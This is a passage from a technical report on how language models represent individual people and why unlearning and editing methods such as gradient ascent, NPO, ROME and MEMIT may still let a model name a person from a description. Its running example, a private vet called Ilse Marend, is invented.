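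Deleting an entity cell would therefore leave most of those facts in the weights. The model could still recall them if something else produced a similar pattern. The researchers triggered this recall by hand when they activated the cell without the name. The cell may still help a developer find which later weights to change, and some removal methods start from the activations that a person's name produces.

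Yona and colleagues used prompts containing the entity's name or a variant of it, such as a misspelling of "Barack Obama", to find every cell. Their study therefore does not show whether a description without the name would activate the same cell, such as "the woman born in 1968 who works as a vet in Oldermark" for Ilse Marend.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can also represent whether it knows anything about a person, separately from who the person is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

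The researchers looked for directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a pattern across the whole list of numbers the model computes at a token, and its activation measures how much of that pattern the list contains. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild the list by combining a few patterns from a large set.

One direction was active almost only on known entities, and another almost only on unknown ones. Both showed this pattern across all four types of entity, so neither identifies a particular person. The unknown-entity direction was active on "Michael Joordan", on the invented player Wilson Brown and on the invented film "20 Angry Men". The directions that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, starting around layer 9 in the smaller Gemma 2 model. This suggests that the model distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar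 ones after processing the name.

Ferrando and colleagues then added these directions to the activations at the entity's name and the tokens that end the user's message. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 test questions, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

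The unknown-entity direction works partly by interfering with the last stage of recall. Adding it reduced how much the later attention heads attended to the name, even for entities the model knew. The attributes could still be present at the name, but less of that information reached the end of the prompt.

A developer could therefore suppress a model's knowledge of Ilse without removing it. If training strengthened the unknown-entity direction whenever her name appeared, the model would respond that it had no information about her, while its weights still held her job, her town and her bankruptcy. The Wilson Brown result shows the opposite risk for a tester, who may mistake invented details about Ilse for knowledge that survived unlearning.

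### How much one neuron represents

Whether a developer can remove one person by changing a few neurons depends partly on what else those neurons do. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic considered single neurons a poor way to understand a model because many respond to several apparently unrelated things. One of their examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If neurons in a language model also respond to both people and unrelated things, changing one to remove Ilse could damage something unconnected to her.

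Work from 2026 is more favourable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tracing a model's computation requires no more neurons than directions from sparse autoencoders. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count.

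Weak activations matter for removing a person. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Deleting it could slightly affect what the model produces about those people too. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or dominant role, but some have unrelated roles. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally had a role related to tornadoes.

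Shone and Dunlap studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adds "John" both for prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent but not specific to one person. A neuron that adds "Ilse" might do so for everybody called Ilse, in which case deleting it would make the model worse at naming all of them.

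Even if every neuron represented only one thing, a model could need many neurons to represent one person. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it, so researchers can interpret the recall even though it involves many neurons.

The number of active neurons also grows with the size of the model. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model had to keep for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still had to keep about twenty times as many per token.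 These counts cover everything the model does with a token, not just recall about a person, so they don't show how many neurons the model would use for Ilse.

### Dedicated and composed codes

A model could represent a person in two ways. In a dedicated code, one neuron or direction stands only for Ilse. In a composed code, the model represents her as a combination of features, such as "vet", "Oldermark", "woman" and the surname "Marend", that it also uses for other people.

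A dedicated code uses one neuron or direction for each person. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 MLP neurons for everything it does, so it can't reserve one for each of the millions of people in its training data. It can have more directions than neurons because directions can overlap. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses the prompt "Michael Jordan plays" to show how weights can store a fact by linking one direction to another, even when a direction doesn't line up with any single neuron. A model could therefore have a dedicated direction for Ilse that a search through individual neurons would miss.

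A composed code needs far fewer parts, because a few dozen shared features can distinguish millions of people, just as shared attributes do in a dataset. But people with similar features are hard to keep apart. If Oldermark had two female vets of the same age, the model would need another feature to distinguish the one who went bankrupt.

Models probably use both. The results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that it has something close to a dedicated code for some famous people, at least for retrieving facts about them. Cammarata reports that small image models have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have separate neurons for specific cars. If language models represent people similarly, a model might have a neuron for Obama but represent Ilse only through broader features, such as one for small-town vets. A larger model might have room for a neuron for her too. No experiment described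 here has tested this on people as obscure as Ilse.

Removal works differently for the two codes. With a dedicated code, a developer can find the neuron or direction for Ilse and delete what it adds, and the model should work as before for everyone else. This removes access through that neuron or direction to the facts about her, but the facts stay in the downstream weights unless the developer changes those too.

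With a composed code, the model may have no feature that belongs to Ilse alone. Suppose "vet", "Oldermark" and "Marend" each add one point to the score for "went bankrupt in 2009". Ilse gets three points. Another Oldermark vet gets two, and so does a Marend relative who lives in the town but has a different job. To bring Ilse down to two, the developer has to remove a point from one of the three features, and everybody who shares that feature loses a point too. Deleting the "Oldermark" feature would damage everything the model can recall about the town.

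Neurons can also respond to combinations of features. If one neuron is active only when all three features are present, the developer can switch it off without removing what the model knows about the other vet and the relative. That neuron would be a dedicated representation of Ilse built from shared features, and it might be in a later layer than the entity cells of Qwen2.5-7B. The model could still retrieve the same fact through a second path that doesn't use the neuron, like the alternative sets of layers that Hochman and colleagues found.

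In a composed code, the shared features include the quasi-identifiers that single Ilse out in a population. Her name would activate the features for "vet" and "Oldermark", and a prompt containing those words could activate the same features without her name.

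## How a model gets from a description to a name

A description of Ilse Marend that mentions only her birth year, job and town may activate a model's features for "vet" and "Oldermark". To name her, the model still has to give a high probability to "Il", the first token of "Ilse". A model that correctly completes "Ilse Marend works as a" may be unable to do this.

### Two directions of one fact

Suppose the training text mentions Ilse Marend only once, in the sentence "Ilse Marend is a vet in Oldermark". When the model predicts "vet" during training, her name is already in its input, so the update to its weights makes "vet" more likely after her name. When it predicts "Il", the start of her name, its input doesn't yet include "vet" or "Oldermark", so no update makes her name more likely after those words.

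Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

P(name | description) = P(description | name) × P(name) / P(description)

A program with a complete list of names could find Ilse with this rule by calculating the right-hand side for every name and choosing the name with the highest result. A language model doesn't go through a list of names when it predicts a token. To answer immediately, it usually needs weights that map the description to the name.

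### Synthetic biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) measured the difference in *Physics of Language Models* using 100,000 fictional people. Each biography gave the person's name first, then their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They trained models on everyone's biography and on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked the same kinds of questions about the other half.

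The best-prepared models supplied the right attribute more than 96 per cent of the time when given a name, but they almost never supplied the right name when given attributes, even when the question listed all six and asked only for a first name. Allen-Zhu and Li tried rewording the biographies, shuffling the sentences, repeating the full name in every sentence, using larger models and including 50 times as many people. Accuracy in supplying names rose only when they put the name after some of the attributes, for example by starting the biography with the birth date and giving the name in the second sentence.

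They found a similar gap in GPT-4, which could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9 per cent of the time but the preceding one only 0.8 per cent of the time. They offer this only as an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what text GPT-4 was trained on.

Berglund and colleagues found the same failure independently in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. According to *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025), GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time in their tests, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent. For instance, it might know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but be unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. When they trained models on fictional facts in one direction, the correct answer in the other direction was no more probable than a random one.

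*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested models on artificial facts and found that they fail in this way because of word order, not because they haven't learned that "mother of" and "son of" are inverse relations. Models trained on text in both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

### Reverse training

If the order of the text causes the problem, a developer can change the order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. In one version they reversed the words but kept names whole, so the sentence about Ilse would become "Oldermark in vet a is Ilse Marend". In another they cut the text into random chunks and reversed their order. The model still predicts from left to right, but in the reversed text the job and the town come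 before the name.

They repeated the experiment with the fictional biographies, one set written from templates and another by a language model. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models gave the correct full name, with the range across the two sets.

| Attributes in the question | Ordinary training | Reversed, names whole | Reversed in random chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 97.8–99.0 | 98.9–99.8 |
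| Four | 0 | 92.2–98.8 | 97.8–98.5 |
| Three | 0 | 78.7–87.8 | 80.7–94.9 |
| Birth date only | 0 | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 |

Golovneva and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the position of the name. In the reversed biographies, the name comes near the end, after the other attributes, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together and can't predict it from just one. Some of the fictional people may share a birth date, but Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model that could look people up by birth date should still get some of those questions right.

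A model therefore can't necessarily name Ilse from a description that singles her out in a population. Suppose the local newspaper always introduces her as "Oldermark vet Ilse Marend". Her town and job provide about 20 bits of information, while her town and exact birth date provide about 24. Even so, the model might name her from her town and job but not from her town and birth date, because it never read her birth date before her name. This is an inference from the fictional biographies.

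Reverse training helped much less with real text. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text and asked them to name celebrities given their parents' names. With ten attempts per question, reverse training raised the success rate from under 4 per cent to 10.4 per cent. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, instead added what they call identity-bridge data, which raised a one-billion-weight model's success rate on reversal tasks from near zero to 50 per cent.

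A model that can answer both from name to description and from description to name may have learned each direction separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fixed the reversal curse by showing a model a fact with the name hidden and training it to write out the complete fact. When they never hid the name, reverse accuracy fell to zero. They also found that the model's activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Given the difference between two activations, a simple classifier could not tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts.

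Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions as separate entries. They looked only for simple linear relationships, so the two could still be connected in a more complicated way. If the entries are separate, a developer could remove everything the model recalls from Ilse's name, and the model could still recall her name from her description. Some edits do work in only one direction.

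### Newer and reasoning models

In large commercial models, the gap between the two directions is now much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For each fact they wrote direct questions, whose answer came later in the passage, and reverse questions, whose answer came first. They counted only facts that a model could reproduce when given the passage up to that fact. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of these facts from direct questions and 74 per cent from reverse ones. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from nine percentage points to two.

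This doesn't contradict the experiments with fictional people. Other web pages may state the same facts in the opposite order, and Calderon and colleagues could not control the models' training data. They found that the models could usually recognise an answer they could not produce. When the questions were multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

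Obscure facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro could reproduce 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages in context, compared with 99.5 per cent from the most-viewed pages. Without reasoning, it could reliably answer questions about 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it could reproduce and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for the obscure facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. These figures are likely to be too high for Ilse, because a local vet probably appears in less text than anyone with a Wikipedia page. But the ability isn't limited to encyclopedia questions, since some 2026 models can name 15 to 28 per cent of people from a transcript without searching the web.

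### Text that puts the description first

A model learns to name Ilse from her description most directly by training on text that puts the description before her name. Ordinary text often has this order. A newspaper might report that "Oldermark vet Ilse Marend has filed for bankruptcy", and her practice's website might have the heading "Veterinary surgery, Oldermark" above her name. Training on each example makes her name more likely after the town and the job.

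Allen-Zhu and Li, and Golovneva et al., measured this effect in fictional people, but it isn't clear how many such sentences a model would need about a real person, and one might not be enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each fictional person a single biography and taught the model to answer questions only afterwards, it could recall 9.7 per cent of attributes even when given the name. The high scores came from models trained on five differently worded biographies per person.

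If a developer removed only the model's response to "Ilse Marend", the path from "Oldermark vet" to her name would probably survive, because it doesn't need her name as input. The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found respond at the last token of a name, so the model would already have written Ilse's name by the time such a cell could respond to it. Removing the cell might stop the model from adding that she went bankrupt, but it wouldn't stop the model from identifying her.

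To block this path, the developer would also have to make the model less likely to produce her name after a description of her. Those descriptions can vary in wording and in which attributes they include.

### Proposing names and checking them

A reasoning model can answer a reverse question using only forward recall, because it can draw on the text it writes before its answer. If asked to name the vet in Oldermark who was born in 1968, it could list vets in the area, recall where each works and when each was born, and choose the one who fits. Each check goes from a name to facts about that person, the direction ordinary training teaches best.

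*Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) compared this kind of check with a direct reverse lookup, using facts about parents and children. To find a parent's child, the forward check scored each candidate child by how probable the parent's name was after the child's. The reverse lookup scored each candidate by how probable the child's name was after the parent's, with a correction for common names. The researchers then trained new models on the answers each method selected. On the questions used in training, models trained on the forward check's answers scored 13 to 15 percentage points higher than those trained on the reverse lookup's. Models trained without any parent-to-child answers stayed below 3 per cent. The forward check kept its advantage when the researchers did not add the right answer to the candidate list themselves.

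That experiment scored the candidates from outside the model. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked at what models write when they reason about simple factual questions. The models often listed candidate answers and recalled related facts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but did so after listing the kings in order.

Some of the benefit of reasoning does not depend on its content. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent, close to the 27.9 per cent they report for normal reasoning. They attribute this to the extra computation the model can do while processing more tokens. But lists of related facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length, even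 after the researchers removed any statement that gave away the answer. A reasoning model may therefore name Ilse without having checked any candidates.

The calculation for a check is short. Suppose the model proposes three vets and considers them equally likely at first. It gives "was born in 1968" a probability of 0.5 after Ilse's name and 0.02 after each of the other two names, about whom it knows nothing. By Bayes' rule, Ilse's probability is

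0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02 + 0.02) ≈ 0.93

If a developer removes the model's response to her name, the model responds to it as it does to an unfamiliar name, like the other two vets' names. All three vets now get 0.02, so each has a one-third chance of being picked and the check no longer works.

The model could still find her by elimination. Suppose it knows that the other two were born in other years and gives 1968 a probability of only 0.001 for each of them. Ilse's probability is then

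0.02 / (0.02 + 0.001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.91

In this invented example, the model has no information about Ilse but can still identify her by elimination because it has enough information about everyone else on the list. Changing how it responds to her name wouldn't prevent that.

Elimination works only if her name is among the candidates. For a celebrity, the model can probably generate most of the plausible candidates itself. For a small-town vet, it might get the name from text that describes her before naming her, from what it learned about her father's clinic, or from a list of local vets in the user's prompt.

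The model might also check the wrong facts. On one set of questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 41.4 per cent of answers were right when every recalled fact was correct, but only 26.4 per cent when at least one was invented. Part of this gap arises because models invent more facts on hard questions, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. If a model invents a birth year for Ilse after unlearning, it could rule her out by mistake.

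### People the model identifies without naming them

A model can also use an intermediate entity that it never writes down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it has to work out that the animal is a spider and then recall how many legs a spider has. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and a model can sometimes answer it without written reasoning.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found the intermediate step inside Anthropic's Claude models. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 texts. In the middle layers, the direction for "spider" was active even though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced it with the direction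 for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions. Swapping the intermediate entity produced the answer for the new entity in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might simply have contained part of the answer "8", so they also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate entity took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the spider first and then uses it to find the number.

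Ilse could be the intermediate entity in the question "When did the vet in Oldermark who was born in 1968 go bankrupt?" The model might identify her internally and answer "2009" without producing her name. She could also be the final answer. If asked for the daughter of the man who founded the Oldermark animal clinic, the model might activate a representation of Pieter Marend and then output "Ilse".

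Models differ widely in how well they do this. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that combine facts the models already know, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent.

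Little-known people are probably much harder to name from a description. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text about 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models could recall up to 97 per cent of single facts, such as a person's birthday or the name of their friend. But when the training text contained only separate facts about the people involved, the models correctly answered only about 1 per cent of questions such as "When was this person's friend born?"

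For other people, Karmim and colleagues added sentences that combined two facts, such as the birthday of somebody's friend without the friend's name. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about these people rose to as much as 76 per cent but stayed at about 1 per cent for everyone else, so the models had not learned a general method of combining facts. The largest model had only 774 million weights, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural texts would have the same effect.

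*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports somewhat better results for larger models, including GPT-4o. They failed to combine two newly learned fictional facts but could succeed when one fact was real and already familiar. A model might therefore connect Ilse to a well-known fact about Oldermark more easily than to another obscure fact about her.

A newspaper story about "the Oldermark vet who lost her practice in 2009" resembles the sentences that Karmim and colleagues added. It connects Ilse's description with her bankruptcy without naming her. A model trained on it could answer the question about the bankruptcy without identifying her, and removing its response to her name would probably not prevent this.

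If the model does identify Ilse internally, the effect of removing her entity cell depends on which layers identify her. While the model predicts a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the candidate entity cells were in layers 0 to 5. A representation of Ilse that first forms in layer 10 can't activate a cell in layer 3. Later layers would have to get the facts directly from that representation, so removing the cell might not affect that step. This is an inference from the cells' positions, not a measured result.

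Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, provides some evidence that a model has to identify the intermediate entity fairly early to use it in the second step. Shi used questions such as "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" and, at the end of the description of the country, inserted the activations that the model produces when it reads the country's name. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and layers 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy from 3–6 per cent to 20–26 per cent. Inserting them in late layers didn't work, although the second step continues to use the country until about layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

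Shi also found that training a model to give a new answer may not change this intermediate representation. Models trained further on a new country for a person stated that country at least 97 per cent of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30 per cent of two-hop questions that depended on it, compared with 51 to 54 per cent for the same chains with their original facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the representation at the description of the country was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62 per cent of questions. A developer could likewise train a model to give a different answer to "Who is Ilse Marend?" while a description of her still leads to the old representation.

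Writing out its reasoning can stop a model from using facts that it could still use silently. If the model writes "Ilse Marend" while checking candidates, her name becomes input and passes through the early layers, where the developer has removed the response to it. This edit may have no effect if the model never writes her name. The chain through Pieter Marend also avoids the edit, because it needs only facts about him and his clinic until the last step, when the model outputs "Ilse".

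## What unlearning and editing methods change

After unlearning, a model can still produce Ilse Marend's name from a description of her if the developer changed only its responses to prompts that contain her name. Most methods compute their changes from prompts that contain the person's name. They differ in which weights they alter and in whether the model also uses those weights to process a description.

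### Training against the forget set

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. For a question x and an answer y, training normally lowers the loss

−log P(y | x)

and gradient ascent raises it, by moving each weight slightly in the direction that makes the answer less likely. Suppose the question is "What is Ilse Marend's job?" and the answer is "vet". The loss is 0.1 when the model gives "vet" a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001, and it has no upper limit.

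The method also pushes harder as the answer becomes less likely. The push on the score for "vet" is proportional to 1 − P, so it is about ten times stronger at a probability of 0.01 than at 0.9. The weights keep changing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can ruin its other abilities. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors. After gradient ascent on the data of 20 authors, Llama 2 7B's score on questions it should still have answered fell from 0.62 to zero. Adding ordinary training on the retain set kept the score at 0.54.

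*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a loss, known as NPO, that slows down as the answer becomes less likely. It uses the ratio r between the probability that the model now gives the answer and the probability that the original model gave it:

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Training lowers this loss, which can't go below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as r falls, more slowly for smaller β. Once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was, the factor is 0.03 with β = 0.9 but still 0.77 with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. On the same 20 TOFU authors, NPO left the model with a score of 0.55.

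Both methods can change every weight in the model, including those that process a description of Ilse. Whether the model still produces her name from that description depends on the forget set. If every question contains her name and every answer is a fact about her, training makes the facts less likely after the name, but nothing in the loss makes "Ilse" less likely after "Oldermark vet". Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model learns to supply a name only when it is trained to predict that name. Unlearning probably works the same way, although they didn't test it.

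A developer can cover this direction by adding questions that describe Ilse and have her name as the answer, like the Taylor Swift question that Li and colleagues used. The forget set could also contain whole passages, with every token counted in the loss. Training on a headline about "Oldermark vet Ilse Marend" would then make her name less likely after that description, though not necessarily after one that gives her birth year.

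### Forgetting weighted by risk

Some combinations of attributes identify a person better than others. In *UnPII*, Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026) try to make a model forget the riskier combinations more strongly by multiplying the loss for each example by 1 + R, where R is a risk index between 0 and 1. The loss can come from gradient ascent, NPO or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, here "I don't know" over the personal detail.

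To calculate R, an organisation scores each attribute from 0 to 1 on seven factors: how well it identifies someone, how sensitive it is, how useful it is to an attacker, how easily it links to other data, how hard it is to change, how widely people expose it, and how serious the legal consequences of a leak are. For l attributes, the index is

r = 0.025 × 7 × l + the sum of the attributes' weighted products

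R = tanh(r)

Each product is an attribute's seven scores multiplied together, and the function tanh keeps the result below 1. The published values fit this formula if the weights multiply each product by about 0.49.

For the combination of sex, ZIP code and full birth date, the scores GPT-4o assigned give products of 0.0004, 0.0138 and 0.0134, which together add about 0.014 to r after weighting. The first part of the formula is 0.025 × 7 × 3 = 0.525, so r is about 0.539 and R is about 0.49. Jeon and colleagues rate a passport number only slightly higher, at 0.513, and sex alone at 0.173.

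The index therefore gives attributes a higher score when they are combined, but the score depends almost entirely on how many there are. Three attributes with products of zero would still score 0.48. Ilse's sex, birth year, town and job score about 0.60 from their number alone, which is higher than the score for a passport number. They would score the same if she lived in the capital, where her chance of being unique is 4 per cent instead of 94. A weight based on how many people share the combination would differ between the two cases.

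Jeon and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,700 invented question-answer pairs, 100 for each of ten single attributes and seven combinations of attributes, and then made it forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. UnPII, which adds an index to existing unlearning methods, improved forgetting by up to 11.8 per cent and retention of other content by up to 6.3 per cent compared with the same methods without the index. A combined score rose by up to 5 per cent, and training took 27.5 per cent longer on average. Not every combination of settings improved. Gradient ascent on the 5 per cent forget set did worse until the researchers halved a constant from its original value of 0.025.

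The gain may be modest partly because the weights differ so little. The riskiest combination in the experiment, a name with a bank account number, counts only about 1.4 times as much as sex alone. The combined score also partly measures whether the model forgets similar details outside the forget set, so forgetting people who made no request counts as a success. The tests check whether an answer reveals the deleted detail, but not whether someone can still single out a person from the remaining attributes.

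### Editing a fact through the name

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one fact by altering the MLP weights in one layer. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), a ROME edit makes a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England".

The table of weights W contains the fixed patterns that the layer's neurons add to a token's list of numbers. If the vector k contains the neurons' activations, the layer adds Wk. ROME treats k as a key and Wk as the value that the key retrieves.

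To edit a fact about Ilse, the software runs prompts containing her name and records the key k* at its last token, "end". It averages the key over several different openings so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer when the layer adds v* at that token. Finally, it changes the weights to

W + (v* − Wk*) k̂ᵀ, where k̂ = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

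C measures how the neurons' activations vary together on ordinary text, and dividing by it keeps the edit from responding to common patterns. The altered layer adds exactly v* for the key k*, and the fraction k̂ᵀk of v* for any other key k.

Here is an invented layer with three neurons, in which C has no effect:

| Where the model computes the key | Activations | Fraction of the edit applied |
|---|---|---|
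| End of "Ilse Marend", averaged over the openings | 3, 4, 0 | 1.00 |
| End of "Ilse Marend", new opening | 3, 3.5, 0.5 | 0.92 |
| End of "the vet in Oldermark" | 0, 1, 5 | 0.16 |

The edit works almost fully whenever Ilse's name appears but barely at all for the description of her. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, say that such edits work for prompts that closely resemble the original but not reliably for paraphrases or reverse questions. When someone describes Ilse and asks for her name, the edit takes effect only after the model has written the name, which is also the limit of removing an entity cell.

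MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends this approach to thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. It collects the keys in a table K and the changes it wants at those keys in a table R, and adds to the weights

RKᵀ (C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ represents the keys whose values should stay the same. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME forces the new value to fit exactly, while MEMIT looks for the best compromise between the new values and the old ones. MEMIT still computes its keys at the name. The papers that introduced the two methods both warn that a fact and its reverse need separate edits. For example, changing what follows "Tim Cook is CEO of" doesn't change what follows "The CEO of Apple is".

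### Edits tested in reverse

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, measured this limit with nine editing methods. They made false edits, such as making Paris the capital of England instead of France, then asked the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?" An edit that worked in both directions would make the model answer "Paris". They used only facts for which the unedited model gave the original answer to the reverse question, in this case "London".

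The table shows the percentage of new facts that Llama 3 8B recalled. AlphaEdit is a newer method similar to MEMIT. The method in the last row leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples.

| Method | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
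| Ordinary further training | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| New fact in the prompt | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

In the yes-or-no version, the question was whether the capital of England is Paris. The higher scores on this version make sense for edits triggered by a name, because the question contains "Paris". In one failure, a ROME edit made Geoffrey Chaucer the author of a Sherlock Holmes story. The model repeated this when asked about Chaucer, but still answered Arthur Conan Doyle when asked who wrote the story.

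These results concern new facts, but Ilse wants an old one to disappear. Suppose a developer edits "Ilse Marend runs the Oldermark animal clinic" so that she runs the bakery instead. Xu and colleagues would test this edit by asking the model who runs the bakery. Ilse cares whether the model still names her when somebody asks who runs the clinic, which they didn't test. They did find that the edits hardly changed the probability of the original answer to the reverse question, but in this example that answer would be the real baker.

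Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models on a dataset of relations and found that editing one fact also changed its reverse and the facts that followed logically from it. They attribute this to how the models had learned to represent relations, so the result may not apply to models trained on ordinary text.

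A developer can also edit both directions. Guo and colleagues did this in diffusion language models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides instead of predicting from left to right. Their method computes two sets of keys from a single sentence, first with the old answer hidden, then with the new answer inserted and the subject hidden. It finds a separate value for each direction. Correct answers to reverse questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in one model and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in another. Editing both directions would be harder for a description of Ilse, which can combine many attributes in many ways, than for a question with one known reverse.

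### Editing everything about a person

Editing a model's many facts about a person one at a time can produce conflicting changes. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works out the changes for one person together. The method collects facts about the person from Wikidata, turns them into prompts and has a language model reword them. It then computes a key for each prompt at the last token of the person's name and drops prompts whose keys add little.

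For each remaining prompt j, the software looks for a change δ_j to the activations h_j that makes the model answer that it doesn't know. It also adds a penalty of

0.05 × ‖(h_j + δ_j) − m‖²

where m is the average of the changed activations for the earlier prompts. This pulls all the changes towards a common result. The software then converts them into new weights with the MEMIT formula and spreads them over several layers. About 70 prompts per person were enough.

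Han and colleagues tested the method on RWKU, a benchmark about 100 real people such as Jackie Chan. The scores below are for Llama 3 8B and roughly measure how much of the correct answer the model gives. A good method lowers the score in the middle column and preserves the one on the right. LoRA is a form of training that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that the model adds to them.

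| Method | Facts about the person | Related facts to keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| NPO, all weights | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| NPO, LoRA | 69.7 | 86.7 |
| MEMIT | 26.6 | 76.4 |
| Consistency-aware editing | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Instructions in the prompt only | 12.8 | 55.7 |

Consistency-aware editing scored higher on removal than any other method that changes the weights, and it harmed the model's knowledge of related facts about as much as NPO did. The edited model typically answers that it couldn't find any information about the person, so the scores don't show whether the information was removed or only suppressed.

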